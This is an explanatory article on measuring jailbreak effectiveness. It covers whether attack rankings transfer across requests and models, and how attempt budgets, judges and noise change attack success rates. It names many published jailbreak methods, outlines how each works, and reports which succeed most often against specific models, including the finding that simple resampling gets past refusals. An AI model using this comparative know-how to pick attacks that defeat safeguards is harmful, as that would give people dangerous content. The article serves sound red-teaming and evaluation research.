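# Whether jailbreak effectiveness rankings transfer across prompts and models

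## What a jailbreak ranking is and why evaluators borrow one

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. Many also run filters to block what the training misses. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get past these safeguards and obtain the forbidden answer. Researchers and hobbyists have found many ways to do this, some of which work far more often than others. A jailbreak ranking orders these methods by how often they work.

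Evaluators often rank jailbreaks where testing is convenient, on milder requests or on a model they can run themselves, and then rely on that ranking for the requests and system they care about. The ranking may not carry over. Evaluators usually borrow a ranking because they lack results on the real target, so they can easily miss it when the ranking is wrong there.

The word "jailbreak" is also used more loosely. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind a draft benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection. In prompt injection, text in a model's input diverts the model from what its designers intended. That text can come from a web page or a tool the model consults, but in a jailbreak the user supplies it to defeat the safety policy.

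### From a request to a success rate

An attack strategy is a general way of rewriting or wrapping a harmful request so that a model answers it. The text it produces for a particular request is an attack prompt. In their survey *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort the published strategies into seven families by mechanism. One family searches for effective text using signals from inside a model, another uses a second language model to draft and redraft the request, and a third spreads the attempt over several turns of conversation.

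One strategy can produce an enormous number of prompts. In building a taxonomy of attacks, MLCommons (2026) found that each mechanism can take many surface forms, so testers have to document which ones they included and why. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the safeguards of commercial models, collected 67 building blocks from public sources and their own work, and counted more than 100 million valid ways to combine them. They call a combination with all its settings fixed a "variant". A variant can still take any request, so it is a strategy in the sense above, but a very narrowly specified one. Ranking broad families is therefore different from ranking variants, and the best variant need not belong to the best family.

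A test then follows a fixed sequence, which Goel and colleagues describe. The tester first sends a harmful request to the model unaltered, to see how the model behaves without an attack. Next, a strategy turns the request into an attack prompt, and the model responds to that. Finally, a judge, which may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model, reads the response alongside the original request and decides whether the attack succeeded. Xu and colleagues explain that the judge does not use the attack prompt because the rewriting may have altered the text so much that nobody could tell from it whether the response meets the original aim.

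Repeating this over many requests gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which the judge counts the attack as a success within a stated budget. The budget is the number of responses the attack may collect per request. ASR counts each request once. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack that succeeds once in several tries at a request scores the same as one that succeeds every time.

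Nguyen and colleagues produced a typical small ranking when they ran eight published attacks on 50 requests against Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). They used a larger language model as the judge. DeepInception, which uses nested fiction, came first with 25 successes. AutoDAN, a genetic search over prompts, had 23, and translation into languages with little training data came last with none. The top two attacks differed by two requests, and the attacks did not have equal budgets. Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the judge, or the number and arrangement of attempts, can reverse the order of attacks.

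### What the ranking puts in order

To describe what such a table estimates, let p(a, x, m) be the probability that attack a succeeds on request x against model m, with the budget and the judge held fixed. We use a probability because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse an attack prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time.

An evaluator seldom cares about a single request. Let D be a distribution over requests, that is, a list of the requests that matter with a weight D(x) for each, the weights adding up to one. The value of an attack is its average success probability over that distribution:

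V(a; D, m) = Σₓ D(x) · p(a, x, m)

A ranking orders attacks by V. The ASR that a tester observes on a sample of requests estimates V and can differ from it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare this to a clinical trial. More of the trial's patients may have survived on the new drug than on the old one, but calling the new drug better is an inference about a wider population and needs further support. "Attack A beats attack B" is likewise an inference about a particular D and a particular m. People tend to omit both D and m when they quote a ranking.

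### Why evaluators seldom measure the target directly

Evaluators borrow a ranking partly because estimating V on the target requests and the target model would require collecting and judging so many responses. Testing 100 attacks on 1,000 requests takes 100,000 responses with one try per pair, or 500,000 with five. A person who spent two minutes judging each of the 100,000 responses would need more than 3,300 hours, which is over a year and a half of full-time work.

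Timm and colleagues had 1,500 variants, 360 harmful requests and four closed commercial models, which comes to 2.16 million combinations. They judged the full run "prohibitively expensive", so they tested in stages. They first tried every variant on 40 requests, eight from each of five domains such as biology and cyberattacks. A variant advanced for a given model and domain only if it succeeded on at least four of the eight. Those variants were then tried on 24 new requests per domain and, if they passed again, on the domain's full set of 72. The first stage took 240,000 attempts, a ninth of the full grid.

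The funnel is a small example of a borrowed ranking, since results on eight requests decide which variants are tested on 72. It is fairly safe because the eight requests come from the same collection as the 72 and the pass mark is low. If the eight results are independent, a variant with a true success rate of 75 percent, the level the study finally required, would fail the screen only about 3 percent of the time. Evaluators who rank attacks on milder requests, or on another model, have no such calculation to rely on.

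Grading is also expensive. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) notes that expert assessment costs too much for studies that produce thousands of responses, which is why the field has turned to automated judges. Experts in the most dangerous subjects are also scarce. FAR.AI paid outside specialists to review 180 technical requests, with two specialists per request, but not to review the responses. Members of its own red team, who were not specialists in those subjects, labelled 600 responses by hand to check the automated judge, and nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were accurate. Answers are much easier to grade when the request is harmless or the correct answer is public. This is one reason evaluators use proxy prompts, which are cheaper or safer requests that stand in for the target requests.

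The danger of the material also leads evaluators to borrow rankings. A successful test on a weapons request gives the tester weapons instructions and a working method for getting more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, add that probing for harmful outputs breaches the developers' usage policies, and that nobody can safely post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks that yield help with biological and similar weapons, but participants sign non-disclosure agreements covering what they find. Some people have therefore measured attacks directly on the requests that matter most, but their results stay private, so everyone else still has to borrow a ranking. Goel and colleagues tested attacks on 39 text models but did not publish the names of the models or the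 attacks.

The remaining obstacle is access to the target model. Developers of closed models offer them only through a paid interface, usually limit the rate of use, and can suspend an account that sends hundreds of weapons requests. Some strategies also need a model's internal gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output, and closed models do not expose these. Evaluators usually turn to a surrogate, a more accessible model that stands in for the target, to build attack prompts, rank them, or both. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) did both in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They generated attack prompts with four small open models, kept the prompts that defeated the most of those four, and used them as a safety benchmark for 13 other models. They explicitly assume that success on the small models predicts success on the rest.

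### Two substitutions that fail for different reasons

Using proxy prompts changes D, and using a surrogate model changes m. Evaluators often do both at once, but it helps to consider the two changes separately because they cause different problems and need different remedies.

A change in the mix of requests can reverse a ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that against some model attack A succeeds on 60 percent of ordinary harmful requests and 10 percent of severe ones, while attack B succeeds on 40 percent and 30 percent. If the proxy set has four ordinary requests for every severe one, A averages 50 percent and B 38 percent, so A ranks first. If the target requests have the opposite mix, A averages 20 percent and B 32 percent, so B ranks first. Only the weights D(x) changed, not how well either attack works on any request. An evaluator who knew the four underlying rates could therefore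 recompute the averages for the target mix without another test. This isn't possible if the proxy set has no severe requests, because the evaluator then has no data on how either attack does on them.

Changing the model changes the success probabilities themselves. If the target has a filter that recognises attack A and the surrogate has none, A might succeed 5 percent of the time on every type of prompt, and no reweighting of the surrogate's results would reveal this. The evaluator needs either some tests on the target or a good reason to believe that the two models respond alike. Such reasons are weakest when the target is a commercial service. Timm and colleagues observe that companies hosting their own models can add defences beyond the model's safety training, and usually do. An open-weight model on a researcher's own machine normally lacks these defences. Some attacks are also specific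 to one model. Xu and colleagues have a separate family for strategies that exploit the quirks of particular models, such as poor handling of certain languages.

The time needed to find a jailbreak can vary with both the type of harm and the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak that worked on one model for biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm on the same model. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies attributes the gap between types of harm to deliberate investment by companies, which have hardened their models against a narrow set of misuse requests and left the rest less protected.

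These figures measure difficulty, which can change a great deal without changing a ranking. If the extra protection around biology halved every attack's success rate, the order would stay the same. The order can change when a safeguard reduces some attacks' success rates more than others'. Davies's explanation makes that plausible, because a filter trained to spot dangerous biology will stop an attack that leaves the request legible more readily than one that disguises it. Testing this would take success rates for several attacks before and after the substitution, not just the hours to a first jailbreak.

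### Who relies on borrowed rankings, and what a mistake costs

Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do, use rankings to decide which attacks to run. They have the budget for only a fraction of the known attacks, so they choose based on earlier experience. The FAR.AI study provides a good test of how useful such experience is. One experienced red-teamer specified 500 variants by hand, favouring techniques with a good record and leaving out those that seemed likely to fail, without tuning them to any of the models under test. Another 1,000 variants were assembled at random. Timm and colleagues counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of requests in at least one domain. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 hand-picked variants qualified, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 hand-picked variants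 and 18 random ones qualified. The red-teamer's prior ranking carried over very well to those two systems. Neither pool produced a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the study cannot show whether experience picked the better attacks there.

When the borrowed ranking is wrong, a red team may choose a weaker attack than the best one available. The difference between the two attacks' success rates is called selection regret. The team wastes queries, but the greater harm is that it may report that the system resisted attacks well when it was only tested against weaker ones.

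An error in choosing attacks spreads further when a benchmark builder makes it, because every model will face the same attacks. Goel and colleagues found that applying attacks cut the share of safe responses from 80 percent to 60 percent on average across their 39 text models. That average counts each attack equally, although two had a large effect and the weakest had almost none. They conclude that results "will depend critically on the choice of tactics". A builder who fills the list with attacks that looked strong only on a surrogate will make every other model appear safer than it is. The models most like the surrogate will look worst, which will mislead anyone who compares products by their scores.

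Developers use rankings to decide what to fix. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists tests on existing datasets, along with red-teaming and automated attacks, as evidence a developer can gather about its safeguards. The networking company Cisco (2026) suggests that organisations publish success rates by strategy family with each model release and hold back a deployment if results worsen on the top three attack procedures. If those top three come from a different model or from milder requests, engineers may spend months fixing a weakness that few attackers would exploit, and a release may pass the check even though its most serious weakness is ranked fourth.

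## What it means for a ranking to carry over

People who report that a jailbreak ranking carried over may mean any of five things. The most demanding claim is that every attack succeeds as often on the target as on the proxies. A weaker claim is that the full order of attacks stays the same, even if their success rates change. An evaluator choosing between two attacks needs only their order to hold, and one who will run a single attack needs only the top-ranked attack to stay the same. The least demanding claim is that selection regret is low, meaning that the attack chosen from the proxy ranking does nearly as well on the target as the best attack there. All five claims also apply to a ranking borrowed from a surrogate model.

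Ties aside, equal rates guarantee the same order, the same order guarantees the same winner, and the same winner guarantees zero regret. The same winner does not guarantee the same order, and the same order does not guarantee equal rates, since every rate can fall sharply without changing the order. Regret can also be low when the winner changes. A proxy winner that drops to third place may have a regret of only a point or two. A developer forecasting how often attackers will succeed needs the rates themselves, but a red team with time for one attack needs only low regret, even if the order changes.

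### Measuring the agreement between two rankings

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of attacks and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. With K attacks there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs. If the rankings agree on C of them and disagree on D, and there are no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (K(K − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. The share of pairs on which the rankings agree is (1 + τ)/2.

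Spearman's rho uses positions instead of pairs. If dₐ is the difference between attack a's positions in the two rankings, then, again without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σₐ dₐ² / (K(K² − 1))

Because rho squares the differences, one attack that moves four places lowers it more than four attacks that move one place each.

Neither coefficient takes account of how far apart the attacks are. Selection regret does. Write V_T(a) for attack a's success rate on the target, and â for the attack that came first on the proxies. Then

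regret = maxₐ V_T(a) − V_T(â)

An invented example with four attacks and two targets shows how far these measures can diverge.

| Attack | Proxies | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 45% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 30% |

On target 1, B overtakes A and the other ranks stay the same. Five of the six pairs keep their order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A and B each move one place, so rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. But the top-ranked jailbreak has changed, so an evaluator who ran A would succeed on 40 percent of requests instead of 45 percent with B, a regret of 5 points.

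On target 2, A stays first but B, C and D are in reverse order. Three pairs agree and three disagree, so tau is 0. B and D each move two places, so rho is 1 − 48/60, or 0.2. Regret is zero because A is still the best attack. For a red team that wants one good attack, the proxies did better on target 2, even though they look nearly useless by either coefficient.

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have the same problem. They choose among decision-making policies using recorded data, because trying a bad policy on, say, a patient could do harm. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on healthcare, reports both regret, which evaluates the final choice, and rho, which helps to show whether a method can find a promising shortlist. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measures shortlists directly with regret@k, which is the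 value of the best option overall minus the value of the best option among the top k. On target 1, an evaluator who shortlisted A and B based on the proxies would have a regret@2 of zero and could find the winner by testing only those two on the target.

A high tau is especially weak evidence that the winner stays the same when the list is long. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied a public leaderboard that ranked 4,576 language models by their average over six benchmarks. When one benchmark that nearly duplicated another was dropped, tau between the old and new rankings was 0.946, so about 97 percent of pairs kept their order, but the leader fell to fourth place. This can happen because tau counts every pair equally, and hardly any of the list's ten million pairs involve a contender for first place.

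### When the order must hold

Some rankings are safe against any change in the mix of requests. Sort the requests into kinds, and let wₖ be the share of kind k and pₖ(a) the success rate of attack a on it. The lead of A over B is then

V(A) − V(B) = Σₖ wₖ · [pₖ(A) − pₖ(B)]

The shares are never negative and add up to one, so A's overall lead over B is an average of its leads on each kind, weighted by the shares. If A beats B on every kind, that average is positive, and A beats B under every mix. If A is ahead on one kind and B on another, at least one mix puts B ahead, such as the mix made up entirely of the kind B wins.

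The mix at which the order flips depends on the size of each lead. If A leads by g points on one kind of request and B leads by h points on the other, B overtakes A once the second kind makes up more than g/(g + h) of the requests. In the previous section's example, A led by 20 points on ordinary requests and B by 20 on severe ones, so the order flips when severe requests pass one half. If B led by only 5 points on severe requests, they would have to exceed 80 percent. An evaluator who finds a crossing therefore still has to check which side of the threshold the target mix is on.

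Medical statisticians call a crossing a qualitative or disordinal interaction. *Quint*, a paper on software for finding patient subgroups, defines this as one treatment working better for some subgroups and the other for the rest. In a quantitative interaction, the benefit varies in size but keeps its direction, so the ranking does not change. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives the example of tamoxifen, which helps against two types of early breast cancer but helps more against one of them. Similarly, an attack whose lead shrinks from 30 points on mild requests to 5 on severe ones keeps its rank. Crossings are hard to detect. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the two most common tests for them as biased and not very powerful, so an evaluator who looks for a crossing and finds none may have missed one.

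Changing the mix can change which entry leads a real leaderboard. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks, and the leader changed in 38 percent of them. Even with weights close to equal, it changed in 12 percent. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods for retrieving skills for AI agents. One method led when a certain type of query had no weight, and another led once that type made up half or more, though no prediction changed.

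The guarantee holds only if the mix of requests within each kind stays the same and the score is a plain average over requests, as ASR is. If "biology requests" are mostly textbook questions on the proxies but mostly laboratory protocols on the target, a method that wins on proxy biology may still lose on target biology. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) shows how the guarantee can fail for a score that is not a plain average. AUROC, a common score for detectors, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In a pooled test, the two cases may come from different groups, so a method can win within every group and still lose overall. Among 595 pairs of methods for detecting a language model's wrong answers, the paper reports 66 in which one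 method won on all four tasks but lost under some mixture of them.

### Strength, difficulty and interaction

Checking every kind of request is laborious, so it helps to know what would make a crossing impossible. Test theory has a simple answer in the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch devised for exams. A pupil's chance of answering a question depends only on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Put attacks in place of pupils and requests in place of questions, and give attack a a strength sₐ and request x a difficulty bₓ. The log-odds of success are then

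log(p / (1 − p)) = sₐ − bₓ

where p is the probability that the attack succeeds on that request. When two attacks meet the same request, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. If A is stronger than B, A has the better chance on every request, and by the argument above it wins under every mix.

The gap in percentage points still changes with the difficulty of the request. If A has strength 1 and B has strength 0, A succeeds 73 percent of the time and B 50 percent on a request of difficulty 0. On a request of difficulty 3, A succeeds 12 percent of the time and B 5 percent. The gap shrinks from 23 points to 7, but the order stays the same. A ranking measured on mild requests can therefore be correct for severe ones even when the success rates are very different.

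Reversals require a third term, the interaction iₐₓ, for whatever depends on the pairing of this attack with this request:

log(p / (1 − p)) = sₐ − bₓ + iₐₓ

B now beats A on request x if B's advantage in the pairing term exceeds A's lead in strength. For instance, an attack that translates requests into another language might do unusually well on requests that need little technical vocabulary. Small interactions don't change the order of attacks that are far apart in strength, but they can reorder attacks that are close together.

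An interaction between attack and request difficulty matters particularly for evaluators who use mild proxies, because a ranking measured on easy requests can reverse on harder ones. The Rasch model excludes this interaction by assuming that all attacks lose log-odds at the same rate as requests get harder. Suppose instead that A's log-odds of success are 2 − 2b and B's are 1 − 0.5b on a request of difficulty b. At difficulty 0, A succeeds 88 percent of the time and B 73 percent. At difficulty 2, A succeeds 12 percent of the time and B 50 percent. The order reverses because A's log-odds fall faster with difficulty, even though the topic stays the same.

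The same reasoning applies when the model changes. If each model's resistance lowered the log-odds of success by the same amount for every attack, any surrogate would rank attacks in the right order for any target. A filter that stops only some attacks violates this assumption because it creates an interaction between attack and model, meaning that the reduction depends on the attack.

There is direct evidence of interactions in jailbreak data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same attack prompts, 1,212 of which each wrap one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 fixed templates. For each model, they estimated each template's strength and each request's difficulty, subtracted both, and correlated the remainders between models. Two models made by repeating the safety training on one pretrained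 model agreed on this remainder much better than two models pretrained separately on the same data. The difference between the two correlations was 0.525, compared with 0.210 before the subtraction. If the remainder were only noise, it would not recur in a second model. Their fit used percentages rather than log-odds, so some of the remainder may come from gaps shrinking near 0 and 100 percent, as in the example above, but that would not easily explain why the remainder depends so much on the pretraining run.

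### Noise can reverse an order that has not changed

This section has so far used true success rates, but an evaluator can only estimate them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas. A success rate p measured on n independent requests has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 5 percentage points when p is near 50 percent and n is 100. If two attacks with that standard error are tested on separate sets of requests, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points.

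A 10-point lead is weak evidence under these conditions. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −4 to 24 points, and one of two equally effective attacks would lead by at least 10 points about one time in six. A lead of this size would reach the usual threshold of statistical significance only with nearly 200 requests per attack.

Checking whether a ranking carried over requires two comparisons, and both are noisy. Suppose A truly leads B by 10 points on both the proxies and the target, and the evaluator measures each attack on 100 separate requests per comparison. The two measured orders will differ about 15 percent of the time. If the true lead is 5 points, they will differ more than a third of the time. Many apparent reversals among closely matched attacks will be due to this noise.

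The cheapest remedy is to test all the attacks on the same requests. Some requests are easy for every attack and others hard for every attack, so when the sets differ, one attack may win because it drew the easier set. On a shared set that luck cancels. Miller's formula for the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

where the covariance is positive if the two attacks tend to succeed on the same requests. Say that out of 100 shared requests both attacks succeed on 37, both fail on 37, A alone succeeds on 18 and B alone on 8. A leads by 55 to 45 percent. Only the 26 requests on which they differ count towards the comparison, and the standard error drops from 7 points to 5. The same 10-point lead is now two standard errors wide.

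Pairing helps more when the attacks are similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, as a rule of thumb, pairing roughly halves the variance, as it does in this example. Two attacks from very different families may agree less than two models do about which requests are easy. Strong interaction therefore makes a reversal more likely and reduces the benefit of pairing.

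Pairing results by request cannot make a very small lead meaningful. In the ranking of eight attacks described earlier, the top two were two successes apart on the same 50 requests. The most favourable case for the leader is that both attacks had the same result on 48 requests and only the leader succeeded on the other two. Even then, the lead could easily be due to chance, because if the attacks were equally effective, the same one would win both of those requests half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time.

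Trying each attack prompt several times and averaging the results also reduces the noise that comes from the model answering differently on different tries. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly, a second try cuts the variance of a single score by a third. No number of tries can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of requests. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging. Either method alone lowers this to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

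These formulas treat requests as independent, which they often are not. Five rewordings of one question about a poison provide closer to one independent observation than five. Miller groups related questions and computes a clustered standard error, which allows for the correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the naive one. Error bars also don't account for systematic mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues are more worried about these than about sampling noise, since a judge that wrongly credits one attack will keep doing so however many requests the tester adds.

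### The winner's score is too high

The attack at the top of a ranking usually got there partly by luck. If 20 attacks all have a true success rate of 50 percent and each is tested on its own 100 requests, the best will score about 59 percent on average. When the evaluator tests that attack on the target with new requests, its score will fall back to about 50 percent, even if the target is identical to the proxies. A drop in the top attack's score is therefore not by itself a sign that the ranking failed to carry over.

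Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this inflation on 14 benchmarks for language models and found between 0.09 and 3.86 points at the top rank. On SWE-bench Verified, where 173 models try to fix 500 software bugs, the two tied leaders had an inflation of 0.9 points. That is more than the median improvement of 0.8 points by which new entries took the lead in 2025. When they redrew the tasks at random and ranked the models again, each leader came first only about 30 percent of the time, and they could not distinguish the top 13 models from one another. Jailbreak rankings generally use fewer than 500 requests, so their inflation is likely to be larger.

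The simplest way to avoid inflating the winner's score is to split the requests, choose the winner on one half and report its score on the other, because luck on the first half does not raise the score on the second. However, a choice made on half the data is more often wrong. Xu and colleagues instead use all the data to choose the winner, then estimate the inflation from repeated random draws of the tasks and subtract it. In a check with 200 random splits per benchmark, their method reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

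An evaluator who selects prompts on one half of the data and scores them on the other has to split whatever could have made a prompt score well by luck, such as the responses or the requests. Chang and colleagues tested whether the prompts that worked best on one model also worked on another. They chose those prompts using half of the model's responses and scored them on the other half, which was right for a question about particular prompts. To support a claim about how an attack does on requests in general, the two halves must contain different requests.

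Selection regret has the same bias because its formula contains a maximum. With the 20 equal attacks, true regret is zero whichever one the evaluator picks. But if the evaluator tests all 20 on the target and calculates regret from the observed scores, the result will average about 9 points. Splitting the target requests helps here too. The evaluator can use one half to find the best attack, then compare its score with that of the proxy's choice on the other half. This estimate tends to be slightly low, since the attack that looks best on half the data may not be the true best.

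### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise also makes two sets of scores look less alike than they are. Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to correct for this. If r is the correlation between attacks' scores in two places, and R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores, then

corrected r = r / √(R₁ · R₂)

Reliability is the correlation expected between two repetitions of the same measurement. To estimate it, an evaluator splits the data in half, correlates the scores from the two halves, and converts the result h to 2h/(1 + h), because the full data are more reliable than either half. Suppose attack scores on the proxies and the target correlate at 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The corrected correlation is 0.60/√(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.80, which would mean that much of the apparent disagreement was noise.

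The correction assumes that errors in the proxy and target scores are unrelated. If both tests use the same small set of requests, or judges that make the same mistakes, the errors will be correlated and the corrected figure will be too high. The correction applies to correlations between scores, not to tau. For tau, an evaluator can compare rankings from two halves of the proxy data. If the tau between those rankings is only 0.7, a tau of 0.65 between proxy and target, measured on samples of similar size, doesn't suggest that the ranking fails to carry over.

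Two models can have a corrected correlation close to 1 and still differ on which template works best. Chang and colleagues applied Spearman's correction to models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random order of their safety-training data. Across 3,212 attack prompts, the rates at which these models failed to refuse had an average corrected correlation of 0.984. Yet the most successful of the 91 templates on one model was also the most successful on the other in only 67 percent of pairs. Larger leads were much more likely to hold. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on the other 2.2 percent of the time.

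## How attempt budgets and judges change the order

Two rankings can also disagree because their success rates measure different things. An attack's success rate depends on how many responses it is allowed to collect per request and on what the judge counts as a success. If either differs between the proxies and the target, the order of the attacks can change even though none has become more or less effective.

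Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each observed rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would lack conceptual coherence, and enrolling more patients would not help. Comparing attacks with unequal attempt budgets is the same mistake. Errors by the judge threaten measurement validity.

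### One response against 392

The paper that introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation reports that it succeeded on 89 percent of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model, compared with 31 percent for an older attack called GCG. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for text to add to the request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

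Chouldechova and colleagues traced the gap between the two figures to how many responses each attack collected per request. GCG searched for 500 steps and then collected one response. Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the best. The 89 percent is therefore roughly the share of requests on which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31 percent is the share on which a single response does. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per response would have a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They suggest that a fairer test would give GCG credit for the best of 392 candidates from its own search.

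They then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20 percent except at the most random settings. When they counted the best of 49 responses, the success rate rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from almost zero to slightly above zero, a small increase that matters a great deal over 49 tries.

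Repetition alone can rival published jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83 percent of them. The requests came from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks that gave each jailbreak about 50 tries. The best jailbreak in that comparison scored 88 percent on this model, and most scored below 60 percent. However, the comparison tried the plain requests, which served as its baseline, only once each.

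The 83 percent can't be compared precisely with the 88 percent because the two teams used different judges. It probably also overstates how often repetition produces something dangerous. Many of the 160 requests are fairly innocent, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Still, the result is good evidence that a large part of a jailbreak's score can come from its attempt budget.

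### Success within K tries

Suppose an attack succeeds on a given request with probability p per try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all K tries fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times, so

P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

The success rate at budget K is the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, averaged over requests. Suppose each attempt with attack A has a 20 percent chance of success on every request, while attack B always succeeds on 30 percent of requests and never on the rest.

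| Tries per request | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 10 | 89% | 30% |

Attack B leads when each attack gets one try, and attack A leads with two or more. With one try, the success rate is the attack's average chance of success per response. As the number of tries, K, grows, the success rate approaches the share of requests on which the attack has any chance of working. An attack that occasionally works on every request therefore gains far more from many tries than one that reliably works on a few requests.

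Real attacks depart from the formula in both directions. Some use each refusal to improve the next prompt, so later attempts are better than the first. Others consist of a few fixed templates and provide no new prompts once those have been used.

### Rankings at matched budgets

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 published attacks on five models with the same call budgets for each attack, using 200 requests from one public benchmark and 100 from another. Every response from the target model counted as one call, including refusals and any responses an attack used to warm up. An attack stopped when it first succeeded or ran out of calls. One safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, judged all the attacks.

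On Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking of two well-known attacks, TAP and Best-of-N, reversed as the call budget grew. TAP uses a second model to grow and prune a tree of candidate prompts, while Best-of-N resends the request with small random changes. TAP led by 60.5 to 43.5 percent at five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0 to 91.5 percent at 100.

He and colleagues also averaged the success rates of eight attacks over all five models, on the set of 100 requests:

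| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 78.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 60.6% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 39.8% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 44.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 54.4% |

PAIR, in which a second model revises the prompt after each response, ranks last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. Seven of the 28 pairs of attacks change order between one call and 100, so Kendall's tau is only 0.5 even though the requests, models and judge are unchanged. But the same attack ranks first at every budget, so an evaluator who ranked these attacks on a single call and then ran the leader for 100 would have had no selection regret.

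The remaining three attacks are small sets of fixed templates. One template from CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, succeeded on 62 percent of requests against Llama 3.1 8B at the first call, and neither PAIR nor Best-of-N reached that rate within ten calls. Because He and colleagues turned off the target models' randomness, repeating a request with the same template would have produced the same response. The success rates of these attacks start high and then stay flat, like that of attack B above.

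He and colleagues randomly resampled the requests 2,000 times for two of the models. The curves kept their broad shape, though some attacks' intervals overlapped at individual budgets. They did not rerun the attacks, so the check doesn't measure random variation in each attack's search.

Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can still differ in total effort, because some also call a helper model. ReNeLLM, which uses a helper to rewrite the request and wrap it in a scenario, reached 60 percent on Llama 3.1 8B with one target call per request, but it needed about 17 helper calls to prepare each one. PAIR needed 13 target calls and only seven helper calls. The choice of helper can also change the results. Replacing one small open model with another raised AutoDAN's average on the larger benchmark from 27.7 to 49.0 percent, while the other six attacks that use a helper moved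 by about five points or less. A published ranking may therefore not hold for a red team that uses a different helper.

Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal when they changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna 7B, an open-weight model. Originally, a rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64 percent of requests, while DeepInception was allowed one response and succeeded on 32 percent. When they cut the rewriting attack to one search and allowed DeepInception five responses, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16 percent and DeepInception's rose to 66 percent.

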